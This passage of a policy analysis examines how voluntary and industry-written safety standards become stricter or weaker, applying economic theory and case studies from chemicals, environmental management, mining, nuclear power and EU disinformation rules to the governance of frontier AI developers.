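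Their main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. At the time, setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it could cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. The benefit to a company was mostly the reputation that came with the standard's name. One plant flew an ISO 14001 flag, and a Wisconsin official called the standard the "gold standard" among programmes of its type. A company could lower its energy bills without joining, so that benefit alone would give it no reason to join.

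The cost also makes membership informative. If every company can join without changing anything, customers learn nothing from membership, and Potoski and Prakash point out that universal membership would do little to distinguish the better companies. A stricter entry requirement gives a clearer signal but keeps more companies out. Twelve members that each add 2 units of effort contribute as much in total as three that each add 8. In AI, it would matter a great deal which three joined, because a few companies build the most capable models.

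Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, compared three programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Programme | Demands on members | Facilities that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A short letter promising to cut at least one of 17 chemicals by any amount | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track | Requirements similar to those of ISO 14001 | About 550 |
| Project XL | The most demanding of the three | About 50 |

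The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the programmes differed in more than strictness. The EPA invited about 8,000 companies to join 33/50, which must have raised its membership. The stricter programmes offered larger rewards, such as fewer routine inspections, which should have attracted members. Coglianese and Nash attribute these programmes' low membership to the agency's political position. An agency that gives favours to the companies it regulates looks bad if one of them turns out to be a polluter, so it screens applicants for its best rewards more carefully, and the screening deters companies. ISO 14001 had about ten times as many American members as Performance Track despite similar requirements, so strictness cannot be the whole explanation.

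Existing members may also want the club to stay small. In *Green Clubs*, an economic model of such programmes, each new member adds to the public benefit but dilutes the reputation that the others enjoy. Members care more about their reputation than about the public benefit, so if the companies run the club, they may set a high entry requirement out of self-interest.

Strict standards alone do not protect a voluntary programme's reputation. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes, warns that members can shirk even strict standards where monitoring and enforcement are weak. Each member then has an incentive to enjoy the programme's good name while doing less than the others. Shirking leads to stricter requirements only where outsiders notice it, because the programme then risks losing its good name, which is all it has to offer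 members.

Club theory fits the Dumfries House Principles, which require almost nothing and attracted most of the leading developers. It fits the European code less well, since that code is much more demanding and 21 companies still signed it in full, one more than signed the Seoul pledge.

### A choice of standards

Companies can often choose who judges them. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the sponsor of a product or idea picks a certifier to persuade potential users. A certifier that sympathises with the sponsor is more likely to approve the product than one that cares more about users, but its approval is less convincing.

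Suppose that customers gain 10 from a sound product and lose 15 from a faulty one. If they believe that 70% of a developer's products are sound, they expect to gain 2.5 from buying even if the certifier approves everything, so the developer can choose the most lenient certifier available. If they believe that only half are sound, they expect to lose 2.5, and will buy only if the certifier rejects at least a third of the faulty products. A less trusted developer therefore needs a stricter certifier. An earlier version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, states the general result that more attractive standards go with friendlier certification and fewer concessions to users.

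This is a problem for AI because the leading companies have the most attractive products. A bigger problem is that, in the model, the users who decide whether to trust the certifier are also the people who suffer if the product is faulty. But a company that buys access to an AI system to write software bears very little of the risk that someone else will use it to make a biological weapon, so the company has little reason to insist on a tough certifier for that risk, however sceptical it is. Choice among certifiers may therefore work tolerably well for ensuring reliability but badly for preventing catastrophic harm.

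Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, consider an environmental group's label and an industry label that compete for the same companies. They find that the environment may do worse with both labels than with the environmental group's label alone, even if both are perfectly accurate.

Suppose six companies meet a strict label that requires 8 units of effort from each, for a total of 48. The industry then introduces a label that requires only 4. Three of the six switch to it, and two companies that had no label join them. The total falls to 44, even though more companies now have a label. If five companies had joined instead of two, the total would have risen to 56. The effect of the lenient label therefore depends on whether it mainly attracts companies that were doing nothing or companies that were doing more.

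*Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods*, a study of 51 agricultural labels, found that labels with industry sponsors had less stringent requirements and provided fewer public benefits, which supports the assumption that the industry's label will be the weaker one. But competition between labels does not always do harm. *Competing eco-labels and product market competition* (Li, 2016) modelled two companies that choose labels partly to compete with each other, and found that two competing labels may produce the same environmental benefit. Both American forest programmes also added requirements while they competed.

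xAI's signature on only one of the three chapters of the European code fits this mechanism. OpenAI's decision to keep its more demanding Preparedness Framework beside the document it wrote for regulators does not.

### Who can block and who writes first

The negotiating procedure can also affect how strict a standard is. *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2003) analyzes a regulator that negotiates with several companies at once. It finds a "toughest firm principle", under which the company that bargains most aggressively over environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

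The regulatory threat example shows why consensus has this effect. Suppose three companies put the chance of a law at 64%, 25% and 4%, the last perhaps because it expects an exemption. By the formula above, the most they would accept is 10, 6.25 and 2.5, respectively. The standard cannot exceed 2.5 if all three must agree, but it can reach 6.25 if two votes are enough. A company with a veto can also demand concessions for not using it, such as a longer deadline or a clause that suits its product.

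A veto also lets a company gain by being stubborn. If it convinces the others that it will never accept more than 2.5, it gets its way even if it would have accepted 5. It can be more convincing by announcing its limit publicly, because backing down would then be embarrassing. If several companies do this with incompatible demands, they may not reach an agreement.

What happens when nobody agrees affects a standard's strictness as much as the need for consensus does. If there would be no rule, the most reluctant company has the advantage. But consensus does not necessarily lower a standard when an existing strict rule would stay in force, because that rule's supporters then have the advantage.

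Whoever writes the first draft also sets a default. The others have to notice each weak clause, propose something better and find support for it in limited time. If amendments need two-thirds of the votes, slightly more than a third can preserve any sentence in the draft, strict or lax. Spotting a missing requirement also takes more work than objecting to a written one. A public authority or campaign group that writes the first draft has the same advantage as a company would.

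Companies also have reason to fight over a standard's rules about revision, because keeping out a clause that requires continuous improvement lets them avoid a negotiation every few years. *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite and Drahos, 1999) describes a "gigantic effort" by American business to keep the principle of continuous improvement out of the ISO 14000 standards, the family that includes ISO 14001. The principle, which expects measurably better results every year, was already in a European scheme. The campaign partly succeeded.

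Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord, and it contains no thresholds or conditions for halting, which fits the idea that the first draft sets the default. The idea that the firm toughest to persuade sets the terms fits the European code less well, because Meta held out and the chairs published the code without Meta.

### Rules that burden rivals

Companies sometimes want a strict rule. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can gain by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs also rise. Lyon and Maxwell list this among the reasons businesses do not always try to prevent regulation.

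Rules with a fixed cost burden smaller companies more. A $5 million annual audit takes 5% of revenue at a company with $100 million in annual revenue, but 0.01% at one with $50 billion. The larger company could reasonably support requiring the audit, either because it believes in audits or because it expects the requirement to leave it with fewer competitors.

The same reasoning implies that large companies will resist a requirement to withhold the most capable models, since it would most burden the leaders, who have those models. A standard shaped by this motive would probably be strict about documentation, staffing and certification but lax about halting. The mechanism can therefore make standards more prescriptive without much strengthening the requirements that would delay a release.

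Braithwaite and Drahos give a more encouraging example in CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The United States restricted them early, with an ozone amendment to the Clean Air Act in 1977, which Braithwaite and Drahos attribute to a split in the industry. DuPont, the largest producer, was ready to make large profits from substitutes. American business and the American government eventually joined environmental groups in persuading Europe and then the rest of the world to restrict CFCs, which led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Braithwaite and Drahos conclude that campaigners can almost never defeat the American and European authorities and businesses together, but can win if one side of the Atlantic supports them.

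A company that already meets a strict national rule may want other countries to adopt it, because its early investment gives it an advantage only if foreign rivals later have to make the same one. For instance, a developer that has already built systems for reporting incidents within 72 hours could benefit if other countries copy New York's deadline.

Germany deliberately uses this rivalry when it sets environmental standards. According to Braithwaite and Drahos, the authorities require the result that the best available technology achieves, but not the technology itself. Companies then compete to reach that result more cheaply. If a foreign company invents something better, German companies get time to match it or buy it, and the requirement rises. Braithwaite and Drahos see this as a way for standards to rise but never fall. This approach would be harder to copy for AI safety, because regulators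 can measure chimney emissions much better than they can measure a model's contribution to catastrophic risk.

The main duties in California's law apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million. That does not fit Aidan Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" of the dominant developers, because he assumes they are using rules to burden smaller rivals.

### Accidents and scandals

Braithwaite and Drahos based their account on interviews with 500 people who had shaped international business regulation. They found that nearly all global agreements began as deep disappointments to the campaigners who had lobbied for them. Many agreements later became much stronger, typically in this order:

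1. Campaigners raise a concern in one or more important countries.
2. Those countries lead the creation of an international agreement, which is weak.
3. A disaster causes worldwide concern, and governments strengthen the agreement.
4. Another disaster brings a second wave of concern, and they strengthen it again.

Their examples include the regulation of medicines after thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and the chemical industry's own Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal gas leak. The Reagan and Thatcher governments let bank capital requirements fall in the early 1980s, then raised them later in the decade after banking crises.

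A weak agreement matters because reformers can amend it. It already has members, meetings and a secretariat, and after an accident, adding a requirement to an existing text is quicker than negotiating a new one. Braithwaite and Drahos therefore advise campaigners to keep a variety of finished proposals ready and to move their resources as soon as a disaster occurs. If nobody has a proposal ready, the public may lose interest before anyone writes one, or the companies may write it themselves.

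The theory warrants some caution because Braithwaite and Drahos studied regimes that exist, and an accident that led to no regime would be easy to overlook. They also found that rules on safety and the environment mostly became stricter, while much economic regulation, such as licensing and exchange controls, became looser. AI safety resembles the first group more closely, but governments might treat it like the second because of the strategic value they attach to AI.

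An accident also affects the content of a standard. People respond to the harm they have just seen, so escapes by AI agents will probably lead to rules about containment and monitoring, not biological weapons. A standard that grew only in this way would not cover a danger until it had done damage. That delay is regrettable but tolerable in most industries, and terrible when the danger could kill very large numbers of people at once.

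The White House accord and NIST's incident practices both came within months of the attack on Hugging Face, which fits the pattern. The European code has not followed it so far, as its text has not changed since July 2025.

### What auditors can check

Auditors can check whether a company filed a report by Friday much more easily than whether its engineers thought carefully about unfamiliar dangers. If the company is rewarded or penalized only for what auditors can check, its staff will spend more time filing reports and less time thinking about dangers. In the standard economic account of this, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave in 1991, stronger rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw a worker's effort away from the tasks it can't.

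Auditing can therefore raise the measured part of a standard while lowering the unmeasured part. The damage depends on whether measured and unmeasured work compete for the same people. A safety team of ten preparing for a yearly audit may have less time for exploratory research. A company that hires separate staff for the audit may lose no research time, and the auditors' questions may even uncover problems the researchers had missed.

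ISO 14001 requires a facility to review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. Auditors can check all of these without measuring pollution, so a facility could in principle pass an audit and still pollute the water. Potoski and Prakash nevertheless think the audits help because they discourage deliberate violations. They also think the management system helps facilities find rules they were breaking unknowingly.

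A metric can also improve without any change in what it is meant to measure. The 33/50 programme relied on companies' own reports of their chemical releases. Companies could stop reporting a chemical once their use of it fell below a threshold, and Coglianese and Nash cite an estimate that up to 40% of the reductions in reported releases came from companies that had stopped reporting for this reason.

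Sometimes the remedy is to check something better. Braithwaite and Drahos recount that treaties requiring governments to prosecute ships for spilling oil had failed. A requirement for equipment that prevents spills, such as separate ballast tanks, worked. It was enforced through shipbuilders, insurers and the societies that classify ships, which had little to gain from cheating and which shipowners could not operate without. Insurers could play a similar part for AI if developers could not get cover without, say, strong protection for their model weights. This approach works when the required safeguard reliably prevents the harm, as ballast tanks do, but nobody has an equivalent safeguard for a model that might deceive its developer.

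Illinois's audits fit this mechanism because they will check whether a company follows its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. The European drafters did the opposite when they dropped the 49 numerical indicators, which would have been among the easiest parts of the code to audit.

### How the mechanisms combine

Accidents can raise standards partly by making a law seem more likely. Suppose an accident raises three companies' estimates of the chance of a law from 4%, 25% and 64% to 16%, 64% and 100%. The strictest standards they would accept rise from 2.5, 6.25 and 10 to 5, 10 and 12.5. The highest standard that can pass then rises from 6.25 to 10 if two votes are enough, but only from 2.5 to 5 if all three must agree. Because a consensus rule reduces the accident's effect, campaigners who want to use a crisis may do better to push for a different voting rule than for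 a particular clause.

The threat of regulation and the benefits of joining a voluntary club usually reinforce each other. A strict club that offers members only a better reputation will tend to stay small. If regulators also examine non-members more closely, companies have another reason to join, and the club can be both strict and large. This is probably the best explanation for why companies signed the European code. But the threat works only on companies that expect the law to apply to them. A developer that expects to escape it because of its size or country will still weigh the burden of joining against the reputational benefit alone.

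A lenient rival standard draws members away from a stricter club and gives legislators who oppose a law an alternative to cite. The planned authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have this effect if its requirements turn out to be mild. Companies that want to burden their rivals can have the opposite effect, because they divide the industry by supporting stricter rules. Legislators find it much easier to pass a law when the largest company in the industry supports it, as DuPont's position on CFCs suggests. The resulting requirements may still favour paperwork, which is often both burdensome for small rivals and easy for auditors to check.

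The hardest disagreement is over whether campaigners should accept weak early agreements. Braithwaite and Drahos think they should accept a vague text and wait for the moment to strengthen it. Fleckinger and Glachant's model gives a reason to refuse, because voluntary action can weaken a threat of legislation that would have produced something better. Both can be right, depending on what the government gives up. A pledge does the public little harm if it leaves the government free to legislate and expires when a law takes effect, as the 2023 White House commitments did on paper. The harm could be great if officials treat the pledge as a substitute for a law, especially if they sign it just before an accident that would have made a law possible.

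## What happened in other industries when private rules became public standards?

Several older programmes have run long enough for researchers to check whether a weak early agreement improves over time, which theory cannot settle. In most of these programmes, companies wrote the first rules and governments then used them in different ways.

| Programme | Who wrote the first rules | Who else took part | What changed later | Link with public rules |
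|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (US chemicals, 1989) | The industry's trade association | Outside auditors, from 2005 | A management system and compulsory certification replaced the original codes | By 2002 the law covered three-quarters of its original activities |
| ISO 14001 (environmental management, 1996) | An ISO committee, with multinationals | National standards bodies | Regulators added their own conditions around it | Some agencies reward certified facilities |
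| Towards Sustainable Mining (Canada, 2004) | The industry's trade association | An advisory panel of outsiders | Costly requirements loosened, cheap ones tightened | Still a private programme |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US, 1979) | The nuclear utilities | Hardly anyone outside the industry | Inspections and grades gained financial consequences | The regulator accepts its accreditation of training |
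| Code on disinformation (EU, 2018) | Online platforms and advertisers | Fact-checkers and civil society groups, in 2022 | Many more commitments, from which signatories choose | Part of the Digital Services Act system since July 2025 |

### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

Trade associations usually lobby for their members and leave policing them to the government. According to Jennifer Nash, the associations that imposed environmental codes were in industries that the public thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. The public saw the American chemical industry in all three ways after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. In polls, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies.

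The Chemical Manufacturers Association therefore made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. It required practices without specifying the results they should achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

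King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether gentle pressure was enough. A federal law had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987, which let King and Lenox follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

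Members were larger and better known than other companies, but they also polluted more for their size and sector. After joining, they cleaned up more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while the rest of the industry sped up.

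The comparison has a selection problem, because companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. A company with old, dirty plants might join to learn from others and still improve slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. It would look more effective than it was if companies that were about to clean up anyway joined to get the credit.

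*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, estimates the effect of joining Responsible Care by looking at regulatory pressure on a company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, membership is a plausible cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learned in New Jersey at its other plants.

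The final version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of this effect is uncertain, but neither the final version nor an earlier draft found that membership reduced pollution on average. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found that pollution per employee rose by 7–9% in several versions of the calculation and did not change significantly in others.

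The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. The same two economists estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%, although another method gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100. The programme probably did better on accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while lawful emissions mostly harm other people. A voluntary code without penalties can still help companies do what is already in their interest.

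### What certification added

The association announced a major redesign in 2002. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association responded to the critical research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Lenox thought the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

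The law had also come to require much of what the code did. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. These figures do not show that legislators copied the code, since the accident at Bhopal could have inspired both. But a member could no longer distinguish itself by doing things that the law required of everyone, so companies began to distance themselves from the programme, and the association needed something new to offer.

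It chose independent certification, which became compulsory in 2005. A voluntary review had existed since 1996, but it did not include checking for legal violations or measuring emissions. Under the new rules, accredited auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

Critics had asked for outside checks, and the association adopted them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after the change, and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents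 either.

Failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, especially for accidents, which are rare. But one simple explanation is that auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals. They did not certify that the goals were demanding or that emissions had fallen. In the terms used for AI standards, assurance rose, but each company still set its own performance level. The annual audits in Illinois will have the same limitation.

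This also complicates the advice researchers drew from the programme's early failure. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or a possible law, often use third parties to check compliance, and have a forum for making new rules. Responsible Care added third-party checks but apparently gained little from them. Such checks may need pressure from campaigners or a possible law to work.

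### Environmental management: better results from a similar audit

Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 sets no limits on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2004) note in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?* that leading multinationals helped develop the standard and then promoted it, perhaps to preempt conflicting national rules.

*Managing a Better Environment* (Morrison, Cushing and colleagues, 2000) reports a two-year investigation of the standard by the Pacific Institute, a research group in California. It points out that a certificate did not even show that a facility was obeying the law, and that American certifiers differed in expertise and in what they examined. Its most serious criticism is that the standard had no meaningful requirement to report results to the public.

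Some American regulators used the standard anyway and added what it lacked, without needing the private text to change. They offered benefits to companies that had a management system and also reported their environmental results, showed that they complied with the law, and involved local residents. This approach would suit AI because a regulator could accept a company's framework as the base, then set its own thresholds and require public reports.

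Large customers also put pressure on companies. Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to get certified by deadlines in 2003 and 2004, which made a voluntary standard nearly compulsory for makers of car parts. Morrison and colleagues warned that suppliers might set up systems that existed only on paper. They also expected national bodies to come under pressure to make certification easier, so that local exporters would not lose business.

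The evidence on results is nevertheless better than for Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. After accounting for each facility's earlier record and for the fact that facilities choose whether to join, they found that certified facilities spent less time out of compliance with the law than they would have without the standard. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) covered over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

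Other researchers were less impressed. In their 2013 paper, Vidovic and colleagues describe several early studies that reported very positive results but relied on questionnaires, often answered by the managers who had chosen certification. In a more careful study, King and others found that certification was a sign to outsiders that a company was working on its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions.

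ISO 14001 certification seems to have worked, while Responsible Care's seems not to have, even though it was modelled on ISO 14001. One possible reason is that facilities usually chose to seek ISO certification, whereas the chemical association required all its members to be certified. If motivated managers are more likely to apply, they may account for some of the improvement under ISO 14001, even after researchers adjust for past performance. Another possible reason is that by 2005 the law already required much of what the chemical companies had promised, which left less for the audits to improve.

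Companies may also avoid audits because of what an auditor might find. Potoski and Prakash compared 59 countries and found that ISO 14001 was more popular where regulators applied strict rules flexibly and without much litigation. Where lawsuits are common, a company that pays an auditor to look for problems may be producing evidence against itself. This is a good argument for compulsory audits of AI companies, since those with the most to hide will be the least likely to volunteer.

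### Mining: loosened and tightened at once

The Mining Association of Canada started Towards Sustainable Mining in 2004 and made it compulsory for members. Mines grade their own performance on matters such as waste storage and relations with nearby communities, and an outside reviewer checks the grades every few years. An advisory panel includes representatives of Indigenous peoples, trade unions and environmental groups.

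*Inside the Velvet Glove*, published in 2021, traces how the programme survived after outside conditions changed and companies began to gain less from taking part. Members might have left, or stayed and ignored the rules. The programme loosened the requirements that cost companies a lot, which kept them in, and tightened those that cost little, which helped it stay credible with everyone else. The study calls these changes "hollowing" and "fortifying", respectively.

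This can mislead an observer. Suppose a programme has a limit on water pollution that costs each mine $2 million a year, and three reporting duties that cost $50,000 each. The association then relaxes the limit, so meeting it costs only $1 million, and adds five more reporting duties.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Yearly cost of the pollution limit | $2 million | $1 million |
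| Yearly cost of the reporting duties | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Total yearly cost to each mine | $2.15 million | $1.4 million |

The association can truthfully say that the number of requirements has more than doubled, but the water is dirtier and each mine spends about a third less on compliance.

The changes to AI rules look similar in places. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and added Risk Reports. The final European code lost its benchmark for securing model weights and gained deadlines for reporting incidents. These additions are useful and some are probably not cheap, so the AI cases don't fit the pattern of hollowing and fortifying perfectly. The pattern could also have arisen without Anthropic or the European drafters planning it, because companies fight hardest over the expensive requirements and reformers win where companies resist least.

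Hollowing can also be defended if the mining programme would otherwise have collapsed, since a weaker version may have protected rivers better than nothing. But *Inside the Velvet Glove* warns that the same changes can stop a programme from dealing with the problem it exists to solve. The paper studied one programme in one country, so it shows how a standard can become stricter and laxer at the same time, but not how often this happens.

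### Nuclear power: inspection with a regulator behind it

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every American company with a reactor, because a second accident might have ended the industry. A presidential commission urged the utilities to set and police their own standards of excellence. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

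INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like and where people cut corners. INPO grades the plant and sends its report to the company's chief executive. It also shows the grades to the heads of the other utilities at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

Utilities have financial and legal reasons to comply, as well as the fear of embarrassment. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in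 the closet". INPO seldom needed the NRC to step in, but a utility that ignored INPO had to expect that it would.

The rules on training show how a private standard became part of public regulation. In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing binding rules. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had called for mandatory requirements. The NRC issued a binding rule in 1993, and it still accepts INPO's accreditation as a way to comply. The private standard, which had at first replaced a public requirement, became a way to meet one, as the European code is for AI companies.

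The industry's record improved greatly. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and nearly 90% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, often a sign that something has gone wrong, fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

It is much harder to show that INPO caused this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all companies tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and in the 1990s competition in electricity markets gave owners a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. INPO and the NRC also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, after years of inspections by both, workers discovered that acid had eaten a large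 cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

INPO does not make its reports public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold the copies it receives. This secrecy is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks rules need public scrutiny. INPO's defenders say that staff speak frankly to inspectors only because what they say stays private. That is plausible, and AI companies could make the same argument for keeping their internal doubts private. But secrecy was tolerable in the nuclear industry because the NRC had its own inspectors at every plant, whereas no government permanently stations staff at AI laboratories in this way.

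### Online disinformation: a longer list, with more freedom to refuse

The European code on disinformation is the closest precedent for the AI code, since the Commission sponsored both and later connected each to a law. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations adopted the first version in 2018. Its 15 commitments covered matters such as labelling political advertisements and closing fake accounts.

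The Commission had also convened a panel of media organisations, fact-checkers, academics and civil society groups to comment on the draft. The panel refused to endorse it, objecting that the code had no clear commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement and therefore did not count as self-regulation. The Commission's 2020 assessment largely supported these objections. Platforms had reported on their work in different ways, often without figures for each country, so nobody could tell how well the code was working.

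The 2022 version was far more detailed, and clearly broader and more prescriptive. Its 34 signatories now included fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups, who worked on the text alongside the platforms and advertisers. It had 44 commitments, broken down into 128 measures, and large platforms had to report every six months using common indicators.

But each signatory chose which commitments and measures to accept, and could change its choices later. Twitter left altogether in May 2023. In early 2025, as the Commission prepared to recognise the text as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the other large platforms revised their choices. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, found that large platforms and search engines had accepted nearly a third fewer measures than in 2022. Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from all fact-checking commitments.

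| Stage | Text | Who signed or left |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 commitments | Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising associations; Microsoft and TikTok later |
| 2022 | 44 commitments, 128 measures | 34 signatories, including fact-checkers and civil society groups |
| 2023 | The same | Twitter left |
| 2025 | Nearly the same | Large platforms accepted nearly a third fewer measures than in 2022 |

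The text therefore kept almost all its requirements even though the platforms had already stopped accepting many of them. The largest change was in which requirements the platforms accepted, and comparing only the published codes would not reveal it.

The timing suggests the law was one reason for the withdrawals. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, and from July 2025 these also cover the commitments the platforms have signed under the code. An auditor can't criticise a platform for neglecting a commitment it has dropped. The Californian law gives AI companies the same incentive to promise less, though in Europe the withdrawals are visible. But politics may have mattered as much. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, and the incoming administration in Washington was hostile to European rules on online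 speech.

A platform that refuses to take part still takes a legal risk. The Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign anything, and the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal when it decides whether a platform has broken the law. But the Commission would have difficulty proving a violation, because the Act does not explicitly require platforms to use fact-checkers to reduce those risks.

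There is little evidence about whether the code reduced disinformation. A 2023 pilot study for the signatories covered six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain and found that disinformation was easiest to find on Twitter. Twitter had left the code by the time the results appeared, but this does not show that leaving caused the problem. Platforms that do little about disinformation may be more likely to leave, because they have less to gain from a code that would expose how little they do.

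Unlike in this precedent, a company cannot officially pick single measures within the AI code's safety chapter, though it can decline whole chapters, as xAI did with two of the three. A company that wanted to avoid one expensive requirement would have to leave the chapter, which would attract attention, or persuade the AI Office that it complied by other means. If a revision allowed companies to sign measure by measure, the code could lose much of its force even with every measure still in the text.

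### Does civil society participation go with stricter rules?

Studies of labels suggest that who founds or sponsors a label affects how strict its written requirements are. A study of 51 agricultural labels found weaker requirements where industry was the sponsor, and a forest programme founded by environmental groups has stricter rules than the industry's own. But environmental groups start labels because they want strict ones, so their labels do not show whether an industry programme would become stricter if it gave those groups a few seats.

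*Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 review by the American non-profit MSI Integrity, examined 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society work together to set standards for business on issues such as labour conditions and land rights. It concluded that the initiatives had not effectively held companies to account or protected people from abuse. Only about one in eight had members of the affected communities on its governing body. MSI Integrity was set up to study and improve such initiatives, so its negative verdict is more credible than one from a lifelong opponent.

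The review has its own selection problem, because people tend to create multi-stakeholder initiatives for problems that governments have failed to solve, such as forced labour in distant supply chains. An initiative could do some good there and still leave the abuse widespread. It is also hard to know what a company would have done without the initiative.

The five programmes show no simple link between outside participation and effectiveness. INPO had almost no outside participation but was probably the most effective. The mining programme had an advisory panel with several kinds of outsider, but its costly requirements still became looser. Fact-checkers helped write a much more specific code on disinformation, but the platforms then withdrew from many of its fact-checking provisions. Participation seems to help get requirements written down, but it does little to keep companies from dropping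 them later.

Outsiders had more influence on Responsible Care, even though they had no vote in it. A law made every factory publish its toxic releases, so King and Lenox could show that members were not improving faster than non-members. According to a federal report King mentions, their research directly helped the programme improve. King and Lenox stress that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. For civil society groups with few staff, compulsory public data may be more useful than a seat on a committee, since they can use the data without anyone's permission.

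### What carries over to AI

Inspecting each other would probably be harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear utilities, even though there are only a handful of leading AI companies, their executives can meet in one room, and an accident at one would damage them all. American utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they lost little by showing another utility's engineers around. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training systems would learn things worth a great deal of money, and both companies would worry about breaking competition law. AI companies would probably need inspectors who work for none of them.

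The small number of AI developers also makes it hard to learn whether a rule works. Researchers needed data from thousands of factories to detect the effects of Responsible Care, and even then they disagreed about how large those effects were. No statistical method can isolate a rule's effect among five or six developers that change their policies at about the same time.

AI also changes much faster than any of these industries. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspection every two years can follow the same equipment and often the same staff. A three-year certificate like the chemical industry's would outlast several generations of AI models. AI auditors would have to return far more often, or check how the company makes decisions and hope that the process still works when the models change. The chemical industry's experience with certified management systems is a reason to be wary of relying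 on checks of the process alone.

The largest difference between AI and the chemical industry is probably measurement. Chemical companies argued over many things, but not over how to measure a pound of arsenic. The disinformation code is closer to AI, because its signatories spent years trying to agree on what to count. If an AI standard depends on a contested measure, such as how much a model helps a novice, a company will find it easier to weaken the standard in practice, because fewer people will notice.

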